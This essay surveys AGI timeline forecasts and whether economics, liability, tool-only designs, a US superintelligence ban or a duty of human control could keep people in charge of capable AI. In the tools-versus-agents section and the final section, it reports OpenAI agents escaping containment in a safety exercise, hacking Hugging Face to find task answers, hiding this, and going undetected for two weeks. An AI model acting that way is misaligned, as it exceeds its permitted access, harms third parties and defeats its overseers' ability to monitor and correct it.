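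The two records are compatible. The Ledger collects the loudest predictions, which tend to come from people with something to sell, and five is a small sample. Todd mostly looks at surveys and things that are easy to count. The result is convenient for Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though the review does score Todd's own forecasts harshly.

Neither record tests whether AI can take over whole jobs. On questions closer to that one, cautious forecasts did well. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's best-known forecast, a 2025 prediction of systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. AI agents still fail at most of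 the freelance commissions in the Remote Labor Index, and robots are poor at housework, so 2026 was too early.

### What forecasters expect now

The shortest well-known timeline is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and produce superintelligence by the end of 2027. The group presented this as the single most likely course of events, though its members' median dates were later. Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and early 2029. This projection depends on the scenario's least tested step, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research.

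In 2025, Dwarkesh Patel argued that models' inability to learn on the job was the biggest obstacle. In November 2026, he wrote in "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development" that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. AI's advances in mathematics were a major reason he changed his mind.

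In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development, would make AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. That is late by the standards of 2026 forecasts, but 76 years earlier than the date AI researchers gave in 2023 for automating every occupation.

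None of these forecasters expects computers to remain assistants for good. The people who do, such as Denning or Landgrebe and Smith, mostly argue from principle and don't give dates or probabilities, so their accuracy is hard to compare with that of the forecasters. The forecasters' views are also weaker evidence than they might be, because people who think about AGI timelines for a living seldom believe that AGI is impossible.

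### How much past error should count

The early pioneers overestimated how quickly AI would progress. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would win the world chess championship within ten years, but it took forty. Recent forecasters have underestimated progress, at least in mathematics and programming. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even the most skeptical computer scientists would have said the time to panic was when AI systems broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened. Aaronson criticizes people who respond by naming a new milestone and forgetting that they doubted the old one.

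That complaint is fair to make against anyone who treated those milestones as a test. It does not show that the remaining gaps will close as quickly, because most of them are in work that a computer cannot check.

Adjusting a new forecast by the error in an old one is unreliable. In December 2024, researchers expected a famous open problem to take AI about 29 years. It took less than two, so they had overestimated the time by a factor of about 17. In 2023, researchers expected machines to be able to do every task in about 24 years. Dividing that by 17 gives a date in early 2025, when machines still could not do every task. Simon and Newell's chess forecast underestimated the time needed by a factor of four. Multiplying the 24 years by four gives a date of about 2119.

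Past errors are more useful for adjusting a new forecast when both concern the same kind of work. Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI to take longer than it did on tasks whose results a computer can check, so it makes sense to move the next such forecast earlier. Their record on whole jobs is much shorter and doesn't show the same error. When forecasting whole jobs, errors in both directions are a reason to give more weight to both early and late dates.

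The failed predictions are not much of a reason to answer "never". Simon and Newell were wrong about when a computer would win at chess and prove an important theorem, but computers eventually did both. The respondents who chose "never" in 2006 did not commit to a date, so nothing since could have proved them right.

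## Whether cost, law or choice could keep capable machines as assistants, 2012 to 2026

Even if the forecasters are right and machines come to do every task at least as well as people, humans might still set the goals and judge the results, either because replacing them would not be profitable or because they insist on staying in charge.

### Comparative advantage

Economists have known since David Ricardo's work in 1817 that people can gain by trading with someone who is worse at everything. For example, a small practice might have one AI system and one architect to draw plans and prepare building permit applications, with the AI better at both tasks.

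| | Plans per day | Applications per day | Plans given up for each application |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Architect | 1 | 2 | ½ |

If the AI works alone and spends half the day on each task, it produces 10 plans and 5 applications. If the architect prepares 2 of the applications, the AI can finish the other 3 in three tenths of the day and draw 14 plans in the rest. The practice gains 4 plans, although the architect could have drawn only one instead. The architect has a comparative advantage in applications, because the practice gives up fewer plans for each application the architect prepares than for each one the AI prepares.

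This works however good the AI becomes, but it assumes that the practice can't get a second AI. If it can, the architect has to compete with the rental price. The AI would need a fifth of a day for the architect's 2 applications, so the practice will pay the architect at most a fifth of what the AI costs per day. In general, a person's highest possible daily wage is

*w* = *c* × *h*/*a*,

where *c* is the cost of running the AI for a day, *h* is how much of a task the person does in a day and *a* is how much the AI does. At $1,000 a day for the AI, the architect can earn up to $200. At $50 a day, the limit is $10, and the architect cannot live on that.

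The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that computing power will stay scarce, so the opportunity cost of using AI will stay high. An AI working on one task can't spend that time on a more valuable one. His argument holds only while demand for AI outruns the supply of chips. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage at something after the tractor arrived, but fewer jobs covered the cost of their feed. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

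Working with the architect also takes the AI time. The architect saves the AI a fifth of a day, so if the AI spends longer than that explaining the work and correcting it, the practice produces more without the architect.

Comparative advantage can protect a person's wage without keeping them in charge. The example doesn't specify who runs the practice. The architect could be filling in forms for houses the AI decided to design, in which case the architect is the assistant.

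### Bottlenecks, liability and human company

A bottleneck is a task that limits the output of a whole process. Suppose an architect spends 80 percent of the time at a desk and 20 percent on site and in meetings. If AI makes the desk work ten times faster, a project takes 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 of the time it used to, so the architect can finish about 3.6 times as many. Even if the desk work took no time, the architect could finish only 5 times as many. The site visits and meetings become the most valuable part of the job, although the practice will keep all its architects only if clients want that many more projects. Bottlenecks like this are one reason radiologists did well after software became able to read scans.

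A task that requires a person is a bottleneck only until a machine can do it too. Even before then, the person may not be in charge, since they might climb into a roof on instructions from software.

Liability protects the human role more directly. If a house extension collapses, the client wants someone to sue and the authorities want someone to punish. Software can't lose a license or go to prison, so a practice may keep an architect to approve machine-made drawings. But legislators could let the AI's maker take responsibility instead, and insurers would probably prefer this if buildings designed by AI collapsed less often.

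Some customers also want a person. People still pay to watch grandmasters play, though a chess program on a phone can beat them, and many patients may want a human nurse for similar reasons. A better machine can't remove this advantage, because the person is part of what the customer is buying. But the advantage covers a limited share of the economy, since few people care whether a person or a machine designed their drains, for example.

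### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), makes the best-known case that people will stay in charge for a long time. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually and under human direction. They separate three processes that run at different speeds. Researchers invent methods such as language models, companies turn them into products such as code editors, and people and institutions learn to use the products. Factory owners took about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors, because they first had to rearrange buildings designed around a steam engine.

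Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last process to take decades wherever mistakes are dangerous, however quickly the methods improve. They also expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, including specifying what it should do and monitoring it. Companies would have a commercial reason to keep control, because a badly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes. They reject the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent.

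In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AGI is not a milestone, because no level of ability will have sudden effects on the economy. But that November they published a joint article with members of the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that AI systems must not make important decisions or control critical systems. So Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people will keep control now depends partly on how soon machines match human ability.

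In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that *AI as Normal Technology* is probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market of 2035. But gradual early effects don't show that a technology is like earlier ones. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself, whereas a capable AI could help a company reorganize its work, train its staff and write the software that connects old systems to new ones. The slow process of adoption might then speed up along with the others.

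AI companies have adopted AI quickly. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. Hospitals will take longer, because AI companies have unusually willing staff and face few regulators. But AI research determines how capable everyone else's machines become. Even where Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the delay, adoption that takes decades can still happen.

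### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists how much would change under each of three possible states of AI in 2030, which were much like those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost any five-day freelance programming job, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if the machine was as cheap and reliable as people are today.

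On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent chance, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The table gives each group's median forecast of yearly growth in the American economy from 2045 to 2049. The AI experts are company staff and policy researchers.

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
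| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the share of adults who have or want a job to fall from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. So they expected most adults to still be in the labor force twenty years after machines became better than people at most work.

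These forecasts are of employment, so they don't show whether the people employed would be directing the machines. The sample is also small, with the main results for economists coming from 69 people. Only about 3 percent of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The respondents answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before most of 2026's advances in mathematics.

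Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. Published models differ as widely. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, mainly because the tasks it can do are worth little or it does them unreliably. Anton Korinek has modeled an economy with AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18 percent a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute income. Korinek's result follows from the wage formula when machines are cheap and can do everything. The economists' milder forecast for the rapid scenario therefore depends on slow adoption or on people still doing some tasks. The scenario allows for both because it refers only to "most" tasks.

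### Tools instead of agents

Engineers could also build machines that are unable to take over. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in a critique of an organization that worried about dangerous AI. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky thought a very intelligent system could work the same way:

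- A tool calculates which action would best achieve a given aim, then explains the action, its likely effects and the alternatives to a person.
- An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, developed a similar idea in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that companies could automate everything with a large collection of services that each do a limited task and stop, so they don't need a single system with goals of its own. One service would design a house, another would look for faults in the design, and others would build new services when people asked for them.

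Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a stricter version in 2025, called Scientist AI. One part would produce theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. The system would have no goals in the world and take no actions. Researchers could use it to choose experiments or to guard an agent. Before the agent acted, the guard would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it.

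Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that competition would favor agents because keeping a person in the loop is slow. If a job has 100 one-minute steps and someone takes ten minutes to approve each one, the job takes more than 18 hours instead of 1 hour and 40 minutes. Branwen also thought agents would become more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses its own experiments and decides what to think about next learns more than one that only answers questions.

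Events have largely supported this argument. Companies now sell agents for programming and research, and OpenAI used about 10,000 of them on the Navier–Stokes problem. GPT-6 Astra could work out the rules of unfamiliar games only by acting in them. A programmer can also easily turn a tool into an agent with a short loop that gets the best next action from the tool, carries it out and returns the result. A company that sells only tools therefore can't guarantee that its customers won't turn them into agents.

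Drexler was partly right, since most of these agents work on a limited assignment from people. But an agent can still go beyond its assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their task, and tried to hide what they were doing. Tools may still be the better choice where safety matters more than speed, but if competitors gain by using agents, it will probably take a law to keep other companies from using them too.

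### A ban on building

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the United States to ban artificial superintelligence. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the ban to any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include human-level AI. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes the bill they published three weeks later as a ban on systems that exceed human ability or could disempower humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

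The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, one of which is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors say current models can automate such research, so the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. That is a sound objection to the drafting if the sponsors want to stop only future systems, but if they also want to stop the systems that would build those, then they intend the bill to cover current AI.

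Gary Marcus, who has long doubted that current methods lead to AGI, also opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary but thinks a permanent ban in the United States alone would leave the country behind. He prefers a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, under which companies could keep developing narrow tools but could build more general and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority that they can control them.

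Some people in the industry likewise reject a pause without an international agreement, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar replied that no other industry gets to set its own level of risk. The bill directs the government to seek agreements with other countries, but President Trump has called AI a race that America must win. The bill has not become law, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Casar now wants the next Congress to pass a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

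A ban could last indefinitely only if every country capable of building the machines joined and inspectors could detect cheating. Inspectors can find a training cluster that draws 650 megawatts. But if better methods keep halving the computation needed for a given result about every eight months, as they did until 2023, the same result will need 1/4,096 of the computation after eight years, or about 160 kilowatts on the same chips. That is roughly the electricity use of 500 British homes, which is much easier to hide. A ban that also stopped research would slow this down, but inspectors would then have to monitor what researchers write as well as the computers they run.

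To last indefinitely, the ban would also have to become less likely to fail over time. If it had a constant 1 percent chance of failing each year, it would have a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and a less than 1 percent chance of lasting 500 years. If the yearly risk started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth of its value each year, the ban would have about a 90 percent chance of lasting forever. Something, such as growing trust between governments, would have to keep making violations less likely even as better methods made them easier.

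### A duty to keep people in charge

On November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Such a rule would allow companies to build machines that match people at everything, as long as people could direct and stop them. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check them, and AI should serve the public good.

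Burnham has proposed that the G20, a group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027, adopt these as a "Manchester Compact". Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thinks the timetable, which leads up to a summit in November 2027, could change a good deal. G20 declarations are not legally binding, and members adopt them by consensus. Britain would therefore need the agreement of Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

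The more basic objection is that nobody knows how to comply. In the letter that Faisal describes, the AI Security Institute told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Monitoring can fail too. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that its agents had broken their restrictions. A government can require companies to keep a person in charge, but a person who learns of a problem two weeks late has not been in control of the machine during that time.

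The duty could also become a formality. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, and warns that they may tend to rely on the output automatically. An architect who approves a hundred machine-made plans a day is unlikely to judge any of them properly. If the machine makes fewer mistakes than the architect, careful checking may even make the plans worse, and the firm will want to stop paying for it. People can keep control without checking every step themselves where a program such as Lean can check the steps for them, but most work has no such program.

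A lasting duty would therefore need reliable ways to stop a machine, people who remain skilled enough to know when to stop it, and voters willing to accept slower or worse results to keep humans in control. Unlike a ban on building human-level AI, which one secret success would end, a duty can survive many violations, as speed limits do, provided that people can take back control afterwards.
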